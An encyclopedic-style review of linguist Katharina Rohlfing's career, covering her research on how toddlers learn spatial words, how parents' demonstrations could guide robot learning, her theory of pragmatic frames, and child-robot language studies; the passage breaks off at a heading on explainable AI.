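# Katharina Rohlfing: from child language and robot learning to explainable AI

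## Training in linguistics and the study of how infants learn "under"

Katharina J. Rohlfing is a German linguist who studies how children learn language and how people and machines explain things to each other. As of 2026, she is professor of psycholinguistics at Paderborn University, where she has taught since 2015. She is also the spokesperson of TRR 318 "Constructing Explainability", a research centre run by the universities of Paderborn and Bielefeld and funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG) since July 2021. According to the German Wikipedia article *Katharina J. Rohlfing*, the fullest account of her career, she is scientific director of the SprachSpielLabor, a Paderborn laboratory for research on language development, child-robot interaction and explaining, and the university's staff pages list her colleague Angela Grimminger as the laboratory's head. The university's list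 of Rohlfing's publications had reached 213 entries by 2026.

Rohlfing's work spans psycholinguistics, developmental robotics and explainable AI. She trained in the study of language and came to the other two fields later. Psycholinguistics is the study of how people learn, understand and produce language; much of its evidence on small children comes from simple experiments, such as giving a child an instruction and watching what she does. Researchers in developmental robotics build robots that learn step by step, using findings about how children develop. Explainable AI, or XAI, is research on making AI systems' outputs understandable to people, for instance by showing a loan applicant why a program turned her down.

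Rohlfing, a native of Tarnowskie Góry in Poland, studied German linguistics, philosophy and media studies at Paderborn and graduated in 1997. In 2000 she also completed a distance-learning course at Kassel on teaching German as a foreign language. From 1999 to 2002 she was supported by a DFG graduate programme at Bielefeld, "Task-oriented communication". Her project there became her doctoral thesis, *UNDERstanding* (2002), on how infants acquire the meaning of "under" and other spatial words. Chris Sinha and Hans Strohner supervised it. The dates of her first degree and fellowships come from the Wikipedia article, while Bielefeld's library record for the thesis confirms the year of her doctorate.

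After her doctorate, she worked on research projects at San Diego State University, the University of Chicago and Northwestern University. The German Academic Exchange Service (DAAD) gave her a postdoctoral fellowship for 2002 to 2003, and in 2004 the DFG awarded her an Emmy Noether fellowship for early-career researchers. According to Wikipedia, both fellowships were for the same project, "Early semantic knowledge about spatial relations". Her co-authors in the following years included Soonja Choi, on how mothers talk during spatial tasks, and Amy Booth, on gestures and word learning in toddlers. Her most important collaborator on "under" was Karla McGregor, a speech and language researcher at the University of Iowa. She later received a Dilthey Fellowship, in 2006, and worked with Bielefeld's robotics groups.

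### Why "under" is a hard word

An adult can teach a child the word "cup" by holding one up, but can't do the same with "under", because the word names a relation between two objects that lasts only until one of them moves. To learn it, a child has to attend to where the objects are rather than what they are. By the age of three, children can use the grammar of a sentence to tell which of these matters. *Can 28-Month-Old Children Learn Spatial Prepositions Robustly from Pictures?* (Rohlfing and Nachtigäller, 2016) cites an experiment in which three-year-olds attended to an object's shape when they learned a noun and to its position when they learned a preposition. The children in Rohlfing's own studies were mostly about a year younger.

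Such a child is also hard to test, because she can give a correct answer without understanding the preposition. Suppose an adult gives a twenty-month-old girl a toy cup and a toy table and asks her to put the cup on the table. She knows the names of both objects and what people do with tables, so she sets the cup on top, and the adult records a correct answer. Then the adult asks her to put the cup under the table, and she sets it on top again. She scores one right and one wrong, but she did the same thing both times and may have understood neither preposition.

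In 1973 the psycholinguist Eve Clark explained such behaviour with two rules that require no knowledge of prepositions. If the second object is a container, the child puts the first one inside it; if it has a supporting surface, the child puts the first one on top. A child who follows these rules seems to understand "in" and "on" but not "under", whatever she knows about the words. So when the objects already suggest the answer, a correct response is weak evidence that the child knows the word.

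Rohlfing's thesis studied this problem in Polish-speaking children between 20 and 26 months old. To remove the clues that ordinary objects offer, she built an apparatus, the HiK-construction, that no child had seen before and whose shape favoured no particular relation. Her first study tested what the children already knew about spatial prepositions. They relied on strategies like those Clark had described, but Rohlfing observed more of them than Clark's two rules could account for, and she attributed them to the children's experience of how people in their culture use things. Because the strategies help a child respond sensibly to what someone has just said, she regarded them as part of communication and called them "co-linguistic" instead of non-linguistic.

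In the second study, Rohlfing tried to teach children the Polish word for "under". After two training sessions, they could follow instructions containing the word, but only in the right situation. They did best with the objects from the training and had trouble when a new object appeared. Rohlfing found no learning effect with the HiK-construction. She concluded that children of this age rely more on the situation than on their knowledge of the word. She also argued more broadly that part of constructing a meaning takes place outside the child, in surroundings that adults arrange according to their conventions.

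The training study shows that children can succeed with familiar toys and still fail with other materials, which is reason enough to test them on more than the materials they have practised with. The evidence that they lack a general meaning for "under" is weaker. A child who fails with the HiK-construction may lack that meaning, but she may also not know what to do with a strange object that has no use.

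A later training experiment had somewhat more favourable results for transfer. In *Facilitating the acquisition of UNDER by means of IN and ON* (2006), Rohlfing worked with forty Polish children aged 20 to 27 months, again over two sessions. She varied the language between groups and tested every child in several kinds of situation. Afterwards, all the trained groups differed from an untrained control group, both in familiar situations and in ones that required them to transfer what they had learned.

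### Gestures, stories and what remains after some days

With McGregor, Rohlfing began to study how time, as well as situation, affects word learning. Researchers distinguish a child's first quick link between a word and its meaning from "slow mapping", the longer process that makes the meaning stable enough to last through a delay and a change of setting. A test right after a lesson can detect the quick link even if slow mapping has not taken place.

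McGregor, Rohlfing and colleagues (2008), in *Gesture as a support for word learning*, trained forty children aged 20 to 24 months to understand "under". One group saw a gesture for the word, in which the adult placed one hand beneath the other while speaking, according to Parenting Science's *The science of gestures*. A second group saw a still photograph of objects in the right arrangement, and a third saw the adult's demonstration without either aid. The team tested all the children before the training, immediately after it, and two to three days later, using both the training materials and new ones.

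Immediately after the training, the groups had gained about equally. Two to three days later, the children who had seen the gesture had gained more than the others, but only on the new materials. The researchers argue that the gesture probably reduced the demands on the children's attention and memory while drawing attention to both the location and the movement involved in "under", whereas a photograph can show only the location.

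This is good evidence that a child's immediate response can differ from her lasting one. It is less certain how much gestures help, because each group had only about thirteen children and the advantage appeared in one of the four comparisons (two kinds of material, each tested at two times). That comparison was the most demanding, though, since the children had to apply the word days later to objects they had not practised with.

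In *A story about a word*, Nachtigäller, Rohlfing and McGregor (2013) taught the German word "unter" ("under") to forty children of the same age as those in the gesture study. In the story version, it rains, and a man goes under the roof because he does not want to get wet. The control group heard a similar number of sentences about the man and the roof, but the sentences did not form a story. Children who heard the stories learned the word better and retained more when tested again a day later. On unfamiliar materials, the stories mainly helped children who already had large spoken vocabularies.

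Rohlfing and Kerstin Nachtigäller, then her colleague at Bielefeld, followed this up in a 2016 study with older children and two harder words, "hinter" (behind) and "neben" (next to), which children usually master after "in", "on" and "under". They divided 46 German-learning children of about 28 months into three groups. Sixteen looked at a picture book while an experimenter told them a four-sentence story about each photograph. Fifteen looked at the same book but heard unconnected sentences of about the same length, with the preposition in the same place. The other fifteen heard the stories but saw toys instead of photographs.

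Each child visited the laboratory four times within two weeks and heard each preposition twelve times in total over three training sessions. In the main test for the picture groups, the experimenter showed four photographs of the same objects in different arrangements and asked, for example, for the one with the rabbit behind the hutch. A child who guessed would be right 25 percent of the time on average.

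On photographs from the training, the story group's score rose from 33 percent beforehand to 41 percent after the first session and 50 percent at the final test. The score of the group that heard unconnected sentences went from 38 to 33 to 35 percent. Only the story group's rise from the first test to the last was statistically reliable. The researchers also tested the children with new photographs and asked them to arrange real toys. The table gives the two picture groups' scores at the final test. It also gives the p-value for the difference in their progress over the study, which is the probability of a difference at least that large if the type of speech had no effect.

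| Final test | Stories | Unconnected sentences | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from the training | 50% | 35% | 0.05 |
| New photographs | 35% | 36% | 0.40 |
| Toys matching the training photographs | 36% | 23% | 0.86 |
| New toys | 45% | 20% | 0.08 |

The paper's title answers its question with a firmer "yes" than these figures support. The children remembered what they had learned about particular pictures for at least a day after the last session. They did not apply it to new pictures, and the hint of success with new toys fell short of the usual threshold for a reliable result. The main finding is right at that threshold. The final test also included two sets of training photographs that the earlier tests had left out, so the rise from 33 to 50 percent is between tests that were not identical, although the change was the same for both groups.

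The study also cannot show whether the passage of time itself helped. Rohlfing and Nachtigäller consider two explanations for the late gain: repetition of the stories on three different days, and consolidation, in which a memory grows stronger after practice ends. But the "immediate" test followed the first training session and the delayed test followed the third, so by then the children had had three times as much practice. The gesture study, which left a gap of two to three days after training, is better evidence that some of the benefit of a lesson can emerge late.

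The two studies also differ in which gains lasted. McGregor's gesture group had an advantage only on new materials, while the children given picture-book stories improved only on familiar photographs. The words, ages and tests all differed, so these results don't show that gestures teach more general meanings than stories do. Choosing among four photographs, for instance, is easier than picking two toys out of three and arranging them. Stories may also help only those children who can follow them. In the story group, children who scored higher on a separate sentence-comprehension test did much better on new photographs at the end (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was 0.25 in the group that heard unconnected sentences.

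The children who trained with toys showed no reliable improvement in arranging those toys. This was the most surprising result, because if children learn spatial words from experience of space, real objects should work at least as well as pictures. The toy group's scores cannot be compared with those of the picture groups because the task with toys was harder, since a child asked to put a rabbit behind a hutch has to resist putting it inside. Rohlfing and Nachtigäller also suspect that the way the experimenter presented the toys affected the result. In the earlier study with "unter", the adult moved one toy into position while saying the preposition. This time, to match the photographs, the experimenter set the toys down already arranged, and the children were not allowed to touch them until the story was over.

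## Bielefeld: what robots could learn from the way parents show actions

In the studies on "under", what a child learned depended partly on how an adult presented the word. At Bielefeld, Rohlfing began to ask whether a robot could use the same kind of help. She already knew engineers there when she finished her doctorate. *Evaluating Integrated Speech- and Image Understanding*, which she wrote with Gerhard Sagerer, Jannik Fritsch and two others, appeared in October 2002 at a conference on multimodal interfaces, which combine several kinds of signal. Sagerer led Bielefeld University's Applied Informatics group. According to Wikipedia, Rohlfing joined it after receiving her Dilthey Fellowship in 2006, but the university's publication list shows that she was working on robot learning earlier. In 2004, she, Fritsch and Britta Wrede presented a "quantitative evaluation" of parents' demonstrations.

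The Volkswagen Foundation gave Rohlfing the Dilthey Fellowship for her project "Educating attention: Symbiosis of language and action". The money came from a programme for the humanities, and some of the results appeared in engineering journals. From 2008 to 2015, she led the "Emergentist Semantics" group at CITEC, Bielefeld's excellence cluster for research on interaction between people and machines.

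In the same period, she was a principal investigator in two European Union projects in developmental robotics. iTALK ("Integration and Transfer of Action and Language Knowledge in Robots") aimed to have robots learn language and action together, and it funded her work with Wrede on how speech helps a learner divide an action into parts. ROBOT-DOC was a training network for doctoral researchers in the field.

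Wrede became Rohlfing's main long-term collaborator. She had a master's degree in computational linguistics and a doctorate in computer science, both from Bielefeld, and had been a postdoc in a speech research group in Berkeley. She knew how to make a computer find patterns in sound and video, and Rohlfing knew the developmental research on infants and how to run studies with families. They have worked together for more than twenty years, and Paderborn University's publication list includes a 2026 chapter led by Wrede in a book that Rohlfing co-edited. Fritsch worked on tracking people's movements by camera. Yukie Nagai, an engineer with a doctorate from Osaka, came to Bielefeld in 2006 and studied how robots might learn to share attention with a person.

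### What a robot does not know when it watches

Suppose a father shows a robot how to stack cups. He leans forward, smiles, lifts a green cup, puts it into a blue one and nods. The robot's camera records all of this, but a robot without knowledge of cups or people cannot identify which movements belong to the task, so it might copy the nod. It also cannot identify where one step ends and the next begins, since the father's hand may hardly stop between them.

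Engineers had methods for dealing with this, but most gave the robot some of the answer in advance. In one method, a robot compared several demonstrations and treated whatever varied least as important, but its designers first had to list what it should compare, such as joint angles or hand position. Other methods reduced the variation by using a second robot as the teacher. *Towards Tutoring the Interactive Robot*, a chapter from the Bielefeld group, proposed relying on human teachers instead, because the way they coordinate speech and movement already organises an action for the learner.

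Infants also watch demonstrations without knowing much about the task, and adults change how they demonstrate actions for them. This modified way of demonstrating is called motionese. The psychologist R. J. Brand and two colleagues introduced the term in 2002, after observers had rated mothers' demonstrations by hand. When showing actions to infants rather than adults, the mothers came closer, were more interactive and enthusiastic, used a wider range of motion, repeated more and simplified more. If parents exaggerate the movements that matter and pause between steps, a learner could detect the exaggeration and the pauses without understanding the action.

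But a robot needs something it can measure, and "enthusiasm" is hard to quantify. Rohlfing, Fritsch and colleagues (2006), in *How can multimodal cues from child-directed interaction reduce learning complexity in robots?*, looked for objective measures in parents' demonstrations of everyday actions to children aged 8 to 11 months. They used a 3D body-tracking system that engineers had developed for human-robot interaction. In a cup-stacking task, parents showed the action first to their infant and then to an adult. The movements differed in roundness and pace. For the infants, parents tended to break a curved movement into several straight ones and to make more and longer pauses. The team also found that the timing and emphasis of speech could help to structure an action.

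### Cups that stand out when a parent stops

The tracking study still assumed that the learner knew to watch the hand that held the cup. Nagai and Rohlfing (2009) removed that assumption in *Computational Analysis of Motionese Toward Scaffolding Robot Action Learning*. They used an existing computer model of visual attention that selects whatever stands out from its surroundings in colour, brightness, edge direction, flicker or motion. A red dot on a green background stands out, and so does one dot moving left among many moving right. The model combines the five features, giving each equal weight, and has no information about hands, faces or cups.

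Fifteen parents, five fathers and ten mothers, demonstrated cup stacking to their 8- to 11-month-old infants and then to their spouses. The task was to put a green, a yellow and a red cup into a blue one. Nagai and Rohlfing ran the videos through the model and counted how often it selected the parent's face, the hands, the cups or something else. They did this for the two seconds before the task, for the task itself (13 seconds on average) and for the two seconds after it.

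During the task, the model selected the parent's face significantly more often with an infant than with an adult as the partner. Just before or after putting one cup into another, parents would stop moving it and talk to the child or smile, which left the face as one of the few things still moving. With adults, they also talked but kept their hands moving, so the face stood out less. A robot could therefore treat a shift of its attention to the face as a sign that a step was about to end or had just ended, though it would have to learn not to imitate the smile.

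The cups' own properties also did more to make them stand out in demonstrations to infants, both before and during the task. When a parent stops moving, there is less motion to distract from a cup's colour and outline. Some parents got a similar result by tapping the first cup on the tray, which made the cup move but left it in its starting place.

One of the paper's main conclusions has weaker support. Nagai and Rohlfing write that motionese highlights the objects' initial and final states, which a robot could compare to infer the goal. The model did select the cups more often before and after demonstrations to infants, but both differences were only statistical trends, short of the usual threshold for a reliable result. The study tested what a robot's attention would pick out of a video, and no robot learned to stack cups from it.

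### How acoustic packaging joins speech to movement

Nagai and Rohlfing's model did not use sound, but parents usually talk while they show something. In 1996 the psychologists Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff had suggested that speech accompanying an action helps a learner divide the action into meaningful units, an idea called acoustic packaging. Brand and S. Tapscott tested it in 2007 with infants aged 7.5 to 11.5 months. The infants watched short action clips, with narration running across some pairs of clips, and then saw pairs of actions without sound. Those aged about 9.5 months looked longer at pairs that speech had not joined, which suggests that they had grouped together the actions that speech had joined.

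Schillingmann, Wrede and Rohlfing (2009), in *A Computational Model of Acoustic Packaging*, turned the idea into software. Lars Schillingmann was a computer scientist in Wrede's field, and the program was designed to run while a person was still talking to the robot. It works in three steps:

1. A speech recogniser marks each continuous stretch of speech between two pauses. It does not need to know the words.
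2. A second component measures how much the picture changes from one video frame to the next. It cuts the video wherever this amount reaches a low point, for example when a hand slows down to hold up a cup. Each stretch between two low points is a "motion peak".
3. A third component compares the times. It puts a motion peak into the same package as the speech it overlaps. If a peak overlaps two stretches of speech, it goes with the one it overlaps longer.

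In an example from the paper, a mother takes a red cup, raises it and says "the red one". After a short pause she moves it over a yellow cup, saying "in the yellow one", and drops it in. Suppose she says the first phrase from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds and the second from 2.2 to 3.4 seconds. If we also make up times for her movements, the program would sort the movements as follows.

| Movement | Time | Overlap with "the red one" | Overlap with "in the yellow one" | Package |
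|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes and raises the red cup | 0.2–1.3 s | 0.8 s | none | First |
| Moves it over the yellow cup | 1.3–2.8 s | 0.2 s | 0.6 s | Second |
| Drops it in | 2.8–3.3 s | none | 0.5 s | Second |

The result is one package for showing the cup and another for putting it away. A second mother puts the red cup straight into the yellow one while saying "the red one in the yellow one", so the program forms a single package that runs from taking the cup to its final position. Schillingmann and his co-authors regard both divisions as meaningful and think a learner could benefit from seeing the same action divided in different ways.

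They tested the program on recordings of eleven parents from the 2006 research, each stacking cups once for a child aged 8 to 11 months and once for an adult. It found significantly more packages in the demonstrations to children, and significantly more motion peaks per package in those to adults. Parents also differed more from one another when addressing adults, since some talked almost continuously and others said little.

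The second result is more informative. Parents take longer when they demonstrate to children, which could explain the larger number of packages, but length alone does not explain why each package held fewer movements. Neither result shows that the program divided the action in the right places. Schillingmann and colleagues did not check this, partly because there may be no single correct division, as their example of the two mothers shows. They also describe errors to which the method is prone. If a parent nods while talking, the program includes the nod in a package, and if a parent holds an object still because its position matters, the program has no motion to record.

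The group then used the program on iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot. In *Acoustic Packaging and the Learning of Words* (2011), Schillingmann and others describe a robot that picks out the colour word its teacher has stressed and repeats it to show the teacher what it has learned. In *Making Use of Multi-Modal Synchrony* (2013), Wrede, Schillingmann and Rohlfing report that packages from speech to infants contain enough overlapping information to connect a colour adjective with the moving object it describes. Learning colour words is a small part of learning language, but it is close to the problem in Rohlfing's earlier research, where a child had to work out which feature of a scene a word referred to.

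These results come from an earlier period of robotics. By 2026, engineers usually teach robots from demonstration by training large neural networks on many recorded examples, often starting with models already trained on images and text. Some systems still divide videos of people where the hand slows.

### Do these cues reveal structure or only attract attention?

A simpler explanation could be that parents' large, slow, jerky movements only keep a ten-month-old interested. Tapping a cup makes an infant look at it without showing her where a step begins. If motionese is only a way of getting attention, a robot that uses it to divide an action into steps will find boundaries that don't match the real ones.

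Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues (2022), in *Which "motionese" parameters change with children's age?*, tried to separate the two functions. They reasoned that parents should need fewer ways of getting attention as children grow older, but that features showing the structure of a task should remain. Anna-Lisa Vollmer had presented a poster with almost the same title in 2009, so the question goes back to the Bielefeld years.

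The parents of 47 children took part. The children were in three age groups, 8 to 11, 12 to 23 and 24 to 30 months. Parents showed how to stack cups, put blocks on poles and place rings in a box. Each task took three steps. The team analysed 84 sets of demonstrations to children and 84 to adults. A program tracked the parents' hands, and the researchers counted a pause whenever the hand stayed below a set speed for more than three video frames.

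At every age, parents moved more slowly, accelerated less and paused more for children than for adults, and their pauses were longer relative to their movements. The differences were large, with a partial eta squared (a measure of effect size from 0 to 1) of 0.66 for speed and 0.54 for the number of pauses. Parents made straighter movements only for the youngest group. Overall, demonstrations were somewhat longer and movements somewhat greater in range for children than for adults, and both measures were highest for the youngest children.

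A second study followed nine mothers and nine fathers from the youngest group for about eight months, until the children were around 17 months old. Again, the difference in roundness disappeared, but the difference in pauses remained. Rohlfing, Vollmer and colleagues conclude that pauses and tempo give the action its structure, while length, roundness and range mainly hold young infants' attention.

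The objection seems to be partly right. Of the two features proposed to robot designers in the 2006 study, roundness now seems to help with attention and pace with showing structure. The division is not perfectly clean, because in the follow-up the difference in pace between demonstrations to children and to adults was smaller at the second visit. A pause can also serve both purposes, as in Nagai and Rohlfing's videos, where it separated two steps and made the cups easier to notice.

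The viewer's age is also only indirect evidence of what a pause is for, because the study did not measure whether children learned more from demonstrations with pauses. Parents might slow down for any child out of habit. As the researchers acknowledge, the tasks were so easy that parents may not have been teaching the adults at all, so some of the contrast may come from whether parents were teaching.

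Better evidence about pauses comes from a 2014 study by Karola Pitsch with Rohlfing, Wrede and others, which examined what infants did while they watched. Of the infants aged 8 to 11 months, 39 percent looked ahead to where an object was going, and 11 percent used a pause to look at the object that would come next. Parents tended to treat such a look during a pause as a sign that the child understood, so the pauses let them check on the child. When a child looked ahead during a movement, parents took it as inattention and changed the range of the movement.

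### From watching a teacher to taking part

If parents adjust to what the infant does, a robot that only watches will miss part of the help infants get. Nagai and Rohlfing had already mentioned experiments in which a simulated robot whose gaze was controlled by the attention model led people to modify their actions much as parents do for infants. In *Robots Show Us How to Teach Them* (2014), Vollmer, Mühlig and colleagues, including Rohlfing, Wrede and Fritsch, studied this with a robot that interacted with people on its own. The robot's feedback influenced how people demonstrated movements to it. The paper criticised earlier approaches for treating teaching as a one-way transfer of knowledge from human to robot.

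Even a robot that used pauses and speech to divide an action perfectly might not know its goal. If someone picks up a snow globe, moves it and puts it down, the point may be to put the globe somewhere else or to make the snow swirl. Wrede, Rohlfing and colleagues argued in *Towards robots with teleological action and language understanding* (2012) that a learner can hardly derive the goal from a single observation, and that children often grasp roughly what an activity is about before they understand its parts. They then try to join in, and learn from the corrections they receive. Familiar patterns of interaction make this possible. Wrede, Rohlfing and colleagues called these patterns "frames", and Rohlfing later developed the idea into her theory of pragmatic frames. In the paper's example, a toddler joins a game with her older siblings without knowing the rules. She knows only that players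 hold cards, take turns with the dice and try to get more cards, which is enough for her to make a move and see how the others react.

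## Pragmatic frames and the professorship at Paderborn

Rohlfing developed her ideas about frames into a theory around the time she took up her chair at Paderborn in 2015. She brought the SprachSpielLabor (roughly "language play laboratory") with her from Bielefeld. *Sprachspiel* is also the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's term for a language game, an activity in which words get their meaning from what people do with them.

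That winter, the parents' newsletter *SprachSpiele am Wickeltisch* ("language games at the changing table"; Nomikou and Rohlfing, 2015) introduced the laboratory to families in Paderborn by describing a study of nappy changing. Iris Nomikou, a member of Rohlfing's group who later moved to the University of Portsmouth, studied how infants come to take part in everyday routines. The researchers filmed mothers and infants at home every month while the infants were three to eight months old. The parents later filled in questionnaires about the children's vocabulary.

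The mothers used speech to divide the routine into steps, much as parents had done when stacking cups. One announced that it was time to pack everything up, paused, and then named each side of the nappy as she fastened it. At three months the infants looked at their mothers for long periods, but by six and eight months their glances were much shorter, and the mothers made their combinations of speech and movement shorter and faster to match. Children's vocabulary at two was related more to whether their mothers had taken account of where they were looking than to how much the mothers had combined speech and movement. This is a correlation, and it may arise partly because some infants are easier to follow and also learn words sooner.

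Rohlfing and Nomikou worked on these early exchanges with Joanna Rączaszek-Leonardi, a psychologist at the University of Warsaw. According to Wikipedia, their joint paper *Young Children's Dialogical Actions* (2013) won a best-paper award from its journal. From 2015 to 2020, the DFG funded a project by Rohlfing and Rączaszek-Leonardi on infants aged 2 to 12 months. The DFG's project description, *Early semantic development*, criticises decades of research for seeking the mechanisms of language learning mainly inside the individual child. It proposes that children learn what they can bring about by speaking to other people, not just which words go with which objects.

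### The argument against mapping

Rohlfing, Wrede and colleagues turned this criticism into a theory in *An Alternative to Mapping a Word onto a Concept in Language Acquisition* (2016). The other two authors were Anna-Lisa Vollmer, who had worked on the motionese studies, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, who works on developmental robotics at Inria, the French national institute for computing research.

On the view they oppose, learning a word means finding the right thing to attach it to. A girl who sees a whisk and hears "whisk" stores a link between the word and her concept of the object. Later, seeing a whisk reminds her of the word, and vice versa.

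Rohlfing and her co-authors counter that a child can attend to an object, hear its name and still not remember it. They cite a 2008 experiment in which the psychologists Jessica Horst and Larissa Samuelson taught 24-month-olds the names of new objects. The adult addressed some children directly while naming an object, and for others named an object they were already handling. Five minutes later, only the children addressed directly remembered the names, although the others had presumably been paying attention to the objects they were handling. Horst and Samuelson thought that the adult's cues had guided attention and memory. Rohlfing and colleagues think that the children recognised a naming routine in which they were supposed to remember something, but the result fits both explanations.

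They also argue that small children rarely set out to learn words. A child learns "binky", a word for a dummy, because people say it hundreds of times while soothing her. She and her parent share the goal of calming her down, and she picks up the word because it matters to that goal.

From this they conclude that the unit of learning is the whole recurring sequence of actions and words, which they call a pragmatic frame. Two partners shape it together as they pursue a goal, and once it is familiar, the learner can learn something new within it. They distinguish a frame's "syntax", the order of words and actions, from its "meaning", the mental operations it sets off in the learner. Both have a surface and a deep level. On the surface, a child sees someone point and expects something to look at. At the deep level, which takes many repetitions to learn, she knows that this is a naming routine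 and that she should pick out one object and remember its name.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello had already proposed giving up the mapping metaphor, but he regarded joint attention, in which child and adult knowingly attend to the same thing, as a condition for learning language. Rohlfing and her colleagues regard it as one useful frame among several. They point to a rural community in Mozambique where people seldom talked to infants during joint attention to objects. Children's vocabulary scores there were related to touch and ritualised play with another person.

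### Bruner's picture book

The theory owes most to the American psychologist Jerome Bruner. In *Child's Talk* (1983), he described "formats", routines in which an adult and an infant each have a part. At first only the adult knows what is going on, so the adult supports the child and gradually hands over more of the task. Bruner distinguished a format's deep structure from its surface. In peekaboo, the deep structure is that something disappears and comes back, and the surface includes whether a hand or a cloth hides it. Rohlfing and her co-authors kept this distinction and added the learner's mental operations, which a robot designer would have to specify.

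Bruner's best-known case after peekaboo is a mother reading picture books with her son during his second year. Vollmer, Wrede and colleagues (2016), in *Pragmatic Frames for Teaching and Learning in Human–Robot Interaction*, break the routine down into steps. In simplified form, it looks like this:

| Step | What stays fixed | What can be replaced |
|---|---|---|
| The mother draws attention to a picture | She points or says "Look!", and the boy looks | The picture |
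| She asks about it | A question that calls for a name, usually "What's that?" | The exact wording |
| The boy responds | He takes his turn | A babble and a smile at first, later a word |
| She confirms and names it | Usually "Yes", then the name | The name, such as "fish" |

The mother says the name in what the researchers call the slot. If the next picture shows a pineapple, "pineapple" goes into the slot and the rest can stay the same. The boy can predict most of what will happen, so he has little else to work out. He also knows from earlier rounds that the new word will name the object she is pointing to, not its colour or what it is doing.

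The routine changes more slowly. At first the mother accepted babbling as an answer. Once her son could produce word-length sounds, she expected those, and later she insisted on real words. When she knew he could name the fish, she asked what it was doing, so the slot for new information moved from the name of the thing to a statement about it.

### What the mapping view still explains

Some of the best evidence for mapping comes from infants who can hardly take part in such a routine. In 2012, the psychologists Elika Bergelson and Daniel Swingley reported that infants aged 6 to 9 months already know the meanings of many common nouns. When a parent said a word for a food or a part of the body, the infants tended to look at the matching picture. Older children can learn something about a word from very few exposures. In a 1978 experiment by Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett, an adult asked preschool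 children to fetch the "chromium" tray, not the blue one. Some of the children still knew something about the word weeks later.

Frames can account for part of this. A six-month-old has been through hundreds of meals and baths, during which people talk about foods and body parts. The children in the "chromium" experiment had never heard the word, but they knew what to do when an adult asked for one of two things, and they had the goal of bringing the right tray. A child who has heard many requests of the same kind may therefore need only one exposure to a new word.

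But Bergelson and Swingley's infants recognised the words while looking at pictures, with no meal in progress. What they had learned at the table therefore included a link between a word and a kind of thing that they could use elsewhere. Rohlfing and her co-authors don't deny that such links exist. They suggest that connecting a word with its referent may be only the last step in a long process that begins with learning to communicate. On that reading, the theory explains how children become able to map words, and calling it an alternative to mapping, as the title does, is too strong.

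An experiment from Rohlfing's group also limits the claim. The researchers taught children new words either in the usual way, by pointing at the object, or in an unfamiliar way, by switching on a light beneath it. The children still learned words with the light. The researchers concluded that new elements "might slow down but not eliminate learning", which suggests that a familiar frame helps but that children can learn without at least some of its parts.

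The paper's largest gap is its lack of an explanation for transfer. Rohlfing and her co-authors acknowledge that they have not explained how a word learned in one frame becomes usable in another. The same difficulty had arisen in her research on "under". Frames explain well why children succeeded with familiar toys, but the theory needs some account of abstraction to explain how some children applied the word to new materials. The mapping view at least has a simple explanation, which is that the child has attached the word to a general concept.

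It is also unclear what counts as a frame. Rohlfing and her co-authors ask whether pointing at an object is already one or only part of one, and leave the question open. Without an answer, it is hard to think of a result that would refute the theory, because almost any successful lesson contains some familiar sequence that one could call a frame afterwards. They do make some testable predictions, for instance that children who have experienced more frames, and more varied ones, will have better language skills later.

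### Robots that could be taught in only one way

The theory led to a practical criticism of robotics. Vollmer and colleagues examined 15 approaches to teaching robots new actions or words, and counted seven that used a single frame, seven that used two and one that used three. Programmers had fixed all of the frames in advance, and no robot learned a new one. But in one approach, by Jonathan Grizou and colleagues, the robot learned part of a frame, namely which of a user's signals meant "right" and which meant "wrong", while it was also learning the task.

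In one of the experiments, for example, a person guided a humanoid robot's arm so that it carried a spoon to a plate of mashed potato and then to a doll's mouth. An experimenter told the system when each demonstration began and ended. The programmers had already specified that the arm's path and the positions of the plate and the mouth mattered. The robot only had to learn how to adapt the path when those positions changed. It could not have learned from a teacher who showed it a wrong movement as a warning, or who pointed out that a spoon must stay level but a fork need not.

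The reviewers chose the 15 approaches for variety, so the results don't represent the whole field. Many of the engineers had also set out to test a learning algorithm rather than a conversation. The counts are less exact than they look. The review describes the spoon experiment as having one frame in its discussion and two in its summary, which again shows how hard it is to tell where a frame begins and ends. But the finding that programmers had fixed the frames doesn't depend on the exact numbers. Since then, large language models have made it much easier for robots to respond to instructions their programmers didn't foresee, though following a new instruction differs from working out a new routine with a partner over time.

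### Learning colour words from a robot

At Paderborn, Rohlfing also studied the reverse case, in which a robot teaches a child. Her main colleague in this research was Nils Tolksdorf, who worked on a joint project with Isabel Zorn of TH Köln, a university of applied sciences in Cologne. The project was about small children's use of media and language learning with robots.

Tolksdorf, Viertel and Rohlfing (2021), in *Do Shy Preschoolers Interact Differently When Learning Language With a Social Robot?*, tested 28 children aged four and five. Each child visited the laboratory four times within two weeks and met Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. In the first three sessions, Nao used six new colour words in a story about its journey to Paderborn University. On the wall, small cloths covered pictures of the things Nao had seen, and the child uncovered the pictures one at a time when Nao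 asked. The researchers chose activities that preschoolers know well and cited the theory of frames as a reason. The test was also a familiar activity, reading a picture book together. The child turned the pages while Nao asked about the pictures, which showed new objects in the colours from the story.

The children took the test after the third lesson and again two to three days later. Shy children were less expressive with the robot throughout. They scored lower than the others on the first test but similarly on the second. Shyness also predicted a larger gain between the two tests.

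The children had no further lesson between the tests, so the shy ones may have known more on the first test than they showed. That would fit the researchers' expectation that shy children do better once a situation is familiar. Their larger gain may also come partly from their lower starting point, since children who score badly on one test often do somewhat better on the next by chance. The study cannot show how much the familiar routines helped, because every child had them. An experimenter also operated Nao throughout. Paderborn University's *Aktuelle Forschungsprojekte* lists a further project on shyness, led by Rohlfing and Kazuki Sekine of Waseda University in Tokyo, which also includes children's behaviour with robots.

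In the laboratory, a parent stayed in the room, the child met the robot before the lessons began and the family could stop at any time. In *Ethical Considerations of Applying Robots in Kindergarten Settings*, Tolksdorf, Siebert and colleagues (2020), including Rohlfing and Zorn, argue that researchers who bring a robot into a kindergarten need to go beyond protecting the individual child in this way and also consider how the technology affects the kindergarten as an institution. They find ethical guidelines for robots in other places, such as assisted living, only partly useful. A later review, *Towards a Policy Development Methodology for Human-Centred IoT Collectives*, identifies privacy, security and liability as the paper's main practical concerns. For example, a kindergarten would have to decide who may see a robot's recordings of the children and who is responsible if the robot injures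 a child.

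## Explanation as a joint activity: the move to explainable AI

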